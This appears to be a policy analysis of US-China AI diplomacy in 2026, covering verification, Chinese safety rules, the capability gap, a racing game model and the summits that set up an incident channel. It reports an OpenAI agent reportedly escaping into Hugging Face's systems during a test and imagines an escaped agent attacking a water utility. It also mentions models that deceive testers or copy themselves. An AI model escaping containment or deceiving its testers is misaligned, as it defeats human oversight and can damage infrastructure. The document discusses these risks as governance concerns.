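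Several of these weaknesses matter less when the checks work together. Anyone hiding a data centre would have to conceal it from satellites, get untracked chips and keep the staff quiet. The best candidate for an agreement is therefore a rule about the largest models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities before release. A ban on small experiments would be almost impossible to enforce. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also predicts severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in weapons.

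Inspectors' access to data centres is likely to be the main difficulty. China already admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to civil nuclear sites, which *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests as a precedent. Several people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai also expressed support, unprompted, for an international standard for AI safety tests similar to the agency's. But agreeing to a standard is much easier than opening a data centre to foreigners, and the United States would have to open its own data centres too.

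### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the two countries can make progress without solving any of these problems. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he agrees with McGuire that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does.

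Sheehan thinks talks would still be useful because nobody yet knows how to keep more powerful AI safe. Each side could learn from the other's methods, starting with the research and procedures least likely to help a rival. He would accept a small risk of helping a rival. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it.

Talks would also give each government a better idea of how the other handles risk. Without information, each is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to believe a Chinese promise to take a risk seriously, but he thinks they could tell from detailed conversations whether their counterparts had thought about it and begun to build safeguards. His view is reasonable, but a well-briefed official can describe safeguards that nobody uses.

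Safety work in one country can help the other without any agreement. In one incident, according to Xiao, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of the American company Hugging Face during a test, and an open Chinese model from Zhipu (Z.ai) helped contain it.

Sheehan's proposal works best for precautions that cost little or bring enough benefit to justify the expense. It resembles Senator Banks's suggested test, under which Washington should ask China only for steps that Washington itself would take even if China cheated. The proposal doesn't help much if safety requires a long and expensive delay, because each government would still fear that the other would carry on. Sheehan admits that his approach may prove insufficient. For that reason, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.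 Such a pact would not require trust, but the checks it would need are not ready.

Some agreements fall between parallel action and a treaty. Graylin and colleagues point to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules to prevent dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. A captain could see at once if the other ship broke the rules. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Violations would be harder to detect there, because a government can keep quiet about an accident in its own laboratory. But each side would have a good reason to report an accident through the channel if silence might make it look like an attack.

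### What China does about frontier safety

Parallel action depends on Beijing having its own reasons to make AI safe. Sheehan calls China's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world, and they include compulsory registration and testing of models. The early rules were mostly about controlling information, but regulators have since required labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots.

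Chinese law contains much less on catastrophic risks. A clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment" for AI but sets no specific test for developers to pass. More detailed standards may follow. China's standards body has announced a compulsory standard on the security of AI agents and set up a working group on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI.

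Some Chinese specialists take extreme risks seriously. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led World Internet Conference report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, lists AI that deceives people, copies itself or escapes human control among the main risks. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release and keeping ways to shut systems down. It also urges caution in developing superintelligence until researchers have shown they can control it. But it leaves out military AI, and it does not represent the position of any government or company.

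Chinese companies have been slower to act. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it described compliance as patchy around the world. DeepSeek did not join a later round of Chinese pledges. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, however, published a plan for managing frontier risks and results from its own tests.

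In November 2026, Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt "red lines" for outcomes that developers should never accept, in areas such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and loss of control. They want developers to be more cautious before releasing an open-weight model because nobody can recall it afterwards. They do not analyse loss of control further because they found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights increases that risk. They present the framework as a foundation for others to build on, which is weaker than a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

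A Chinese state-affiliated think tank reported that most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also tests Chinese models but has kept most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. American officials cannot use those anonymous results to judge a particular company.

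Graylin and colleagues had a similar impression in Shanghai, where they found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as following government rules and pay little attention to loss of control. Several people there argued that American chip controls make this worse, because laboratories short of computing power use less of it for testing. That may be true, but the people making this argument had an obvious interest in getting the controls lifted, and laboratories would not necessarily use additional chips for safety.

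### Whether Beijing means the same thing by risk

Kevin Allison, another contributor to Lewis and colleagues, doubts that the two governments are discussing the same problem. He says they define risk differently, and that Beijing cares most about protecting the Communist Party. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which makes the difference easy to miss. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin and colleagues that in practice the word means security and control of information.

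Allison's objection is a good reason to read the wording of any agreement carefully. A promise to prevent "harmful" AI content could mean blocking instructions for making nerve gas or blocking criticism of Xi.

However, the two governments could want the same precaution for different reasons. A terrorist with a biological weapon would threaten both, and Emily Otto, writing in the same collection as Allison, argues that either country would try frantically to stop an AI that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. China's ruling party wants to control everything, so it has an obvious reason to fear a machine it cannot control. According to Xiao, Xi called in July 2026 for AI to remain "always under human control", but Beijing has not publicly said what it wants from its new talks with Washington.

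How Chinese regulators and companies spend their time is better evidence of which promises China would keep than Xi's speeches are. They have put much more work into controlling content than into preventing loss of control over AI, and Graylin and colleagues expect Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about hacking or about biological and chemical weapons. A Chinese promise to test whether models help terrorists would deserve more confidence than a promise to test whether they can escape human control, at least until Chinese laboratories do more work on loss of control for their own reasons.

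## Is the United States safer keeping its lead or agreeing limits?

Even if China kept to an agreement to limit AI, the United States might not be safer with one. Mast, Banks and Bessent think American security depends on staying ahead, and limits on both countries could let China catch up. Critics think the race is the greater danger, because each side will take risks with AI to avoid losing.

The United States is probably safer with a lead over China than without one, but its lead is only a few months long and doesn't by itself make AI safe. Both countries would probably be better off if they both kept to limits than if they raced all-out. It is much less clear whether either should hold back while the other carries on.

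### Two views of the race

The simplest case for staying ahead is that AI could decide wars and drive economic growth, which would leave the country in second place at the mercy of the first. A lead might also grow, as Mast argues. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain this argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, although they oppose racing. A country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might be 5% more likely to win a war, but one whose AI is 10% better might be 20% more likely to win. They call this effect momentum, and it could arise if AI speeds up economic growth and the leader invests the gains in better AI. They accept that momentum would give a country that is already winning good reason to race harder.

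They think a close race is different, and compare it to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has ten miles to go, should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. The comparison is a persuasive case for agreeing to stop, but not for stopping alone, because a runner who stops while the other keeps going still dies.

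In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib describe two ways an AI race could hurt both countries. Each would spend less on keeping its AI under control, for fear of falling behind. And a country that was losing might attack before its rival became unbeatable. The risk of such an attack would increase with the size of the American lead.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also worry that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might neglect safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or unite its AI companies behind a single national champion. They did not think Beijing saw AI that way yet. They want Washington to keep competing with China while working with it to prevent disasters and reassuring it that the United States does not mean to overthrow its government.

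### How far ahead the United States is

Several groups have estimated the gap by asking how long ago an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. According to the most recent estimate, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index of general ability on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best American model on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

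Government testers found larger gaps earlier in the year. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's June model performed about as well as an OpenAI model released the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months.

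| Chinese model | Ability tested | Gap behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | General | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | General | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights public in November 2026) | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |

The gap probably narrowed during 2026, but the table exaggerates the change because the testers used different methods. AISI's own results are a better guide to the trend. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

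Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went too far. The July article reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of programming, but a joint British and American test published a week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that it trailed the strongest American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In another test, with 41 software flaws, those American models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

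Test scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is. According to Stanford's AI Index, the best Chinese and American models were only 2.7% apart (Caixin Global, 2026), and in October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). However, strong models all do well on many public tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a well-known science test, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps secret, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

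Measuring the gap in months has problems too. New models appear at intervals, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that the gap changes depending on whether the Chinese model is compared with the American model scoring just above it or just below it, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines. Raschka uses the first American model to match or beat the Chinese score, which tends to make the gap look slightly short. He also notes that companies may have reached these levels earlier with models they kept private.

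China is ahead in open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December, and Raschka places it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lead in closed models gives American companies some control over who uses their best systems, but it does little to stop the rest of the world from building on Chinese open-weight models.

### What export controls have done

Brundage and Werner judged in April 2025 that US export controls had slowed China's progress but were only delaying its development of very powerful AI. They also thought the chip shortage had pushed Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently. The American lead has not grown since then, so it is hard to argue that the controls have lengthened it. They may still have helped, because China might have caught up completely without them.

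The controls have probably had a greater effect on how much AI China can run. A country needs chips to use a model as well as to train it, and McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less computing power can run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model. A three-month gap between the best models could therefore understate the American advantage, especially if thousands of copies can work together on research.

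Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid some of the controls by renting American chips in other countries. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said would prevent this (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide Chinese-owned companies with significant computing power from advanced American chips. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

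The rule could make a considerable difference. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the companies said Moonshot expected its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and the rule could delay that model until 2027. But one of these people blamed the missed target partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which are separate from export controls.

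These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Chinese developers may adapt again. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week and said its new design let it match models three or four times its size. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected the restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give it more reason to make its own. If the rule works as Washington hopes, the gap should start to widen in 2027.

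### A simple model of the race

Invented numbers can help show why two countries might race even if both would be better off holding back. Suppose each country chooses once whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A country gets 100 points if it wins the race and 0 if its rival wins, and both lose L points if either causes a catastrophe.

The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if the United States and China both restrain themselves, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins 80% of the time. If both race or both restrain themselves, each has a 50% chance of winning. The table gives the average result for the United States, and China's position is the same with the roles reversed.

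| United States | China | Average result for the United States | If L is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02L | 45 |
| Races | Restrains | 0.94 × 80 − 0.06L | 63.2 |
| Restrains | Races | 0.94 × 20 − 0.06L | 6.8 |
| Races | Races | 0.90 × 50 − 0.10L | 25 |

When L is 200, the United States does better by racing whether or not China does. It gets 63.2 points instead of 45 if China holds back, and 25 instead of 6.8 if China races. China faces the same choice, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 25 points each, although they would get 45 each if both held back.

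If L, the loss from a catastrophe, is above 655, each country should restrain itself even if the other races. Leaving catastrophes aside, racing gains the United States 26.2 points whatever China does (75.2 instead of 49, or 45 instead of 18.8). But racing also adds four percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, an expected loss of 0.04L, which equals 26.2 when L is 655.

Without an agreement, restraint therefore makes sense only if a catastrophe would be more than six and a half times as bad as losing the race. Two people who agree on every probability in the model could still recommend opposite policies because they have different catastrophes in mind. Someone worried about human extinction would probably put L far above 655, while someone thinking of a serious but limited cyber-attack might put it far below.

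### Where the two sides disagree

People also disagree about the other numbers. Mast and Banks think a Chinese victory would be a disaster in itself, so a score of 0 understates their fear. With a score of −100, racing is better until L reaches 1,410. The next table shows how other changes affect the threshold.

| Assumption | Racing is better if L is below |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 655 |
| A win for the rival scores −100 | 1,410 |
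| All the risks double, to 4%, 12% and 20% | 280 |
| Each racer adds only two points of risk, giving 2%, 4% and 6% | 1,390 |
| The risk starts at 10% and each racer still adds four points | 595 |

In the last row, raising the chance of catastrophe under joint restraint from 2% to 10% hardly changes the threshold, because a country cannot avoid that risk by restraining itself. The relevant danger is the amount its own racing adds. Two people could therefore both think AI is extremely dangerous and still disagree about racing, if one of them thinks most of the danger will come whatever the United States does.

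That may help to explain the position of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. His company warns about the dangers of AI, but Brundage and Werner describe him as an advocate of a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI. They think such a world is unrealistic because China has plenty of skilled engineers and will eventually get more chips. They add that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, which should make it harder for the leader to pull away. If they are right, the United States should expect a smaller reward from racing than it gets in the model.

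None of these numbers was measured. Tests can measure what a model can do, but not how much a race between two governments raises the risk of catastrophe. Racing plausibly reduces spending on safety, and Goldstein and Salib give a good reason why, but they do not estimate by how much.

### If the United States starts ahead

The model treats the two countries as equals, although the United States is ahead. Suppose its lead gives it a 70% chance of winning if both countries race, but limits would let China catch up and reduce that chance to 50%. The United States would then prefer racing over a perfectly enforced agreement as long as L is below 175.

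This is the strongest argument against limits in the model, because it would apply even if China could be fully trusted. It is a quantified version of the R Street Institute's worry about restraining American companies. But it applies only if the limits help China catch up. An agreement to test models before release, for example, could slow both countries about equally and leave the gap much the same. And if a catastrophe would be several times worse than a Chinese victory, the United States should accept limits even if that means losing its lead.

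### If the two countries shared the result

In the model, one country still wins even if both restrain themselves. Goldstein and Salib instead propose that the two countries jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, since a model costs almost nothing to copy. Each country would get its own version of the lab's models and a roughly equal share of the computing power to run them. Goldstein and Salib think disarmament suits nuclear weapons better than AI, because building fewer missiles frees money for schools or hospitals, while giving up advanced AI also means giving up new medicines and economic growth.

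The model changes considerably if the countries can share the result. Suppose a shared result is worth 50 points to each country and a win by the rival is worth −100. If China restrains itself, the United States should do the same when L is above 185. If China races, the United States should race too unless L is above 1,410. Between those two figures, each country does best by copying the other. Each would keep an agreement if it could see the other keeping it, so verification would be especially valuable in that range.

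Fear of losing therefore makes a reliable agreement more attractive, as Goldstein and Salib argue, but it also makes holding back alone more frightening. Their argument is a much stronger case for a deal than for American restraint without one.

The joint laboratory itself seems unrealistic. It would have to outperform every American company while giving China the kind of model weights those companies are trying to protect. Goldstein and Salib recognise that either country could secretly build something better, and they rely on the laboratory staying ahead. They do not explain how two governments that distrust each other would keep it ahead.

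Smaller steps may be easier than the model implies, because real governments can revise their choices. One government could delay a single release or publish a safety test, wait to see what the other did, and stop if it got nothing in return. That would limit the harm from misplaced trust, though a secret breakthrough could still end the race before the other side had time to respond.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

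The model also assumes that racing always adds danger. Supporters of an American lead could reply that a country far enough ahead can slow down when its AI becomes dangerous, and use the time to make it safe without falling behind. If this cuts the risk from 6% to 3% when the United States races and China restrains itself, racing is the better choice in that case as long as L is below 2,860. If China races too, the United States has less of a lead and so less time to slow down, and the threshold stays at 655.

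Defence against hacking is the best example of a lead giving people time to prepare. AISI argues that people who protect computer networks can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which lack the same safeguards. AISI estimates that they had only four to seven months, but fixing a known flaw can take much less time.

Preventing loss of control is a different kind of problem, because nobody knows how long it will take to solve. Three months might be enough to run extra tests on one model, but researchers are unlikely to work out in that time how to control systems much more capable than today's. The American lead would shrink with every month they spent trying.

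The lead also belongs to several competing companies. On CAISI's secret programming test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. If one of these companies paused development for three months, it would probably lose its place to the other long before a Chinese company overtook it. The leading American companies would have to slow down together to use the national lead for safety, and that would probably take a government rule or an agreement among them. Vance and Kratsios want America to stay ahead, but they have argued against the kind of regulation that could make those companies use the lead for safety.

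## Why does Washington negotiate with Beijing while rejecting global rules?

The Trump administration dislikes AI regulation at home and rejects it internationally, but in 2026 it began talking to Beijing about AI. Trump and Xi met three times that year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September, their governments agreed in writing to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel, a direct line for telling each other about dangerous AI events. Reports of other agreements, such as a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, are based on what American officials said afterwards.

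The administration objects to creating international bodies and putting duties on American companies, and talks between two governments need not do either. This explains why Washington was willing to talk to Beijing, but not why it waited until 2026. The timing was probably due to alarm at what new American models could do.

### Beijing, May

Before Trump's state visit of 13–15 May, officials quietly explored reviving talks with China on an emergency channel for AI. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report drawing on officials' accounts, Anthropic's new model Mythos had alarmed both capitals. Chow reported that Mythos, which came out in April, showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Just before the visit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those in many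 other areas.

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He added that the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance for the benefit of the whole international community.

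Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of upcoming talks on "AI protocols". He ranked them among the meeting's three most important achievements, alongside the talks on trade and investment, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Both governments expected talks but described them differently. Guo used the word "governance", which the New Delhi declaration had left out, and presented the dialogue as a service to the world. Bessent spoke of "protocols", which sounded more like a practical arrangement between two countries.

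The two governments announced little more for months. In July, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Reuters that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problems. He thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

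### New York and Washington, September

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but it was only the first under Trump.

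Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Since Washington proposed the talks' most concrete result, this counts against the view that they are mainly a Chinese device for winning concessions. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters, in an article ThePrint carried, that the Chinese side doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

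On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he and Xi would discuss AI, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and politely said the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, but he did not call for leaving things as they were.

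The two governments' written accounts of the summit match each other much more closely than their leaders' remarks do. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, and each describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The similar wording suggests that officials negotiated it together, which makes it the best evidence of what the two sides agreed.

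The most visible difference between the two governments' accounts is the dialogue's name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to adopt the term. But Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The accounts also differ on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by" November and Beijing "in" November.

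Xinhua lists AI seventh of the eight results. It also says the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government published a list of AI risks to discuss, a definition of an incident or a rule about when to report one.

### Shenzhen, November

Before the next summit, Bessent set out aims that went well beyond the September text, which committed the two sides only to exchanging views. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

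Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should step up contacts and coordination on AI, prevent risks and keep the technology under human control. The report presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump had accepted.

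Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Until someone says what the guardrails are, the difference between "joint" and "minimum" hardly matters.

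Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Bessent's words leave the agreement's scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without asking anyone would break the rule about any decision, but the attack might be too small to break the one about major actions.

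The understanding may be genuine, and Xi's remark about human control is consistent with it. But Xi did not mention the armed forces in that remark, and a treasury secretary's interview is a poor record of a military commitment. Either government could later say it had promised something much narrower.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Bessent's remarks: talks to come on "AI protocols" | Foreign ministry briefing: the leaders agreed to a dialogue between governments |
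| New York, September | Bessent's remarks: the US proposed notifying each other of national-security incidents | Commerce ministry briefing: the first AI dialogue took place |
| Washington, September | In writing: a Super Intelligence Dialogue, meeting again by November, and an incident channel | In writing: an AI Dialogue, meeting again in November, and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Remarks by Trump and Bessent: joint guardrails, and humans involved in military decisions | In writing: Xi called for coordination and human control |

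It is unclear whether the two governments have held another round of the dialogue. The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the promised November exchange. By early December, there was no public record of a separate session between officials.

There is also no public sign that the incident channel is operating. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi are expected to meet a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to announce that the channel is open.

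### How an incident channel would work

James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said that China's rulers don't want "rogue AI agents" breaking into their computers and water utilities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). A channel between Washington and Beijing would need to address threats like these.

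Imagine that an American company is testing an AI agent, which escapes and breaks into the controls of a Chinese water utility. The Chinese operators see an intrusion coming from American computers, and it looks like an attack by the US government. If the channel worked well, events might go as follows:

1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that it is serious enough to report.
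3. A designated office in Washington contacts its counterpart in Beijing over a line that both sides know is genuine. It explains what happened, which systems are at risk and that the government did not order the intrusion.
4. Chinese specialists compare the message with their own records, disconnect the utility and ask for anything that would help them stop the agent.
5. The two offices keep talking until the agent is under control.

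This could prevent a great deal of harm, but the steps are hard to carry out. Washington cannot report an accident it doesn't know about, and when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during the summer, private companies were the first to deal with it. A channel between governments would work better if both countries required their AI companies to report dangerous incidents quickly, as Senator Banks has suggested the United States consider.

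The two governments also need a threshold for using the channel. Berkowitz notes that they have not made clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each would tell the other. Bessent's proposal for incidents affecting national security would cover the water utility. It might not cover a model that deceived its testers but never left the laboratory, though the other country might want to know about that. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress had urged the two sides, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

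Each government would also have reasons not to report a failure. Doing so could embarrass a leading company or show a rival where American or Chinese systems are weak. If the accident's effects had not yet spread abroad, an official might reasonably hope that no other country would find out.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message, because an American government that had attacked the utility on purpose could also call it an accident. The message would need details that Chinese specialists could check, such as the addresses of the computers the agent was using and a way to recognise its activity. Including them would make the message more convincing because a real attacker would not want to help the victim stop the attack.

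Contact between the two governments also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so a reply that needs approval from several ministries could come too late.

Even a fast and honest channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. It would not limit what either country builds, test a model before release or warn other countries within reach of an escaped agent. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, also quoted in ThePrint, hopes for a channel through which the two sides could share observations and jointly monitor incidents. That would be more useful than an emergency line, but the two sides would have to trust each other with much more information.

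### Whether Beijing traded safety talks for chips

McGuire, the former Biden official, and other opponents of concessions warned that Beijing would use talks about safety to get looser export controls. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests for the Washington summit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the May and September summits, but his presence doesn't show what anyone offered.

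But Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the channel without getting the controls lifted. Xinhua's September list of eight results does not mention chips. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened the controls, including those on renting American chips abroad, but Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI. The leaders left without a new agreement on advanced technology, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

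The main American concession on chips in this period was Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, five months before the Beijing summit. The decision may have earned him some goodwill in Beijing, but it is a poor example of Beijing trading safety talks for chips, because there were no such talks at the time.

The evidence therefore counts against the strongest form of the warning, that Beijing will discuss safety only in exchange for chips. The evidence is weak, though, because Beijing gave up very little by exchanging views, and China benefits from an incident channel as much as the United States does. If Washington asked for a larger concession, such as access to Chinese data centres, Beijing might well demand something in return.

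Besides chips, China may have wanted progress on trade. The officials who discussed AI in New York were also negotiating tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. They might have agreed to the AI dialogue partly to help secure those terms, but neither government has said so.

### What Congress wants from the talks

A week before the Washington summit, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the United States and China had no reliable way to tell each other about AI risks. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they asked for shared safety standards and "red lines", a standing crisis channel, measures to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers.

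Senator Cantwell and her 16 colleagues asked for more in their letter of 23 September. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they wanted a formal agreement and talks between the two governments on standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification" of anything they agreed. Verification would be the hardest to deliver because many of the necessary tools are not ready.

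The summit nominally met the House Democrats' request for a channel but produced no red lines. The senators got a dialogue and no formal agreement.

Leading Republicans have mostly accepted talks but want less from them. An incident channel would probably meet even Banks's standard, that Washington should ask China only for steps it would take anyway. The parties are therefore less likely to fight over the channel than over red lines or any agreement that restrains American companies.

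Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Walkinshaw wants the dialogue with China to continue. They could question Bessent about the talks in hearings, but they cannot negotiate with China themselves. If Cantwell's formal agreement were a treaty, it would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which would require considerable Republican support. Trump can set up an incident channel without a vote in Congress.

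But Congress could help the channel last by funding a permanent office to run it. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in 2025, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the American side was staffed. The new dialogue depends heavily on Bessent, so it could fail the same way when he leaves office.

### Weighing the explanations

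The administration says it prefers dialogue to governance. After the Washington summit, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on superintelligence, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump made a similar distinction in November. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

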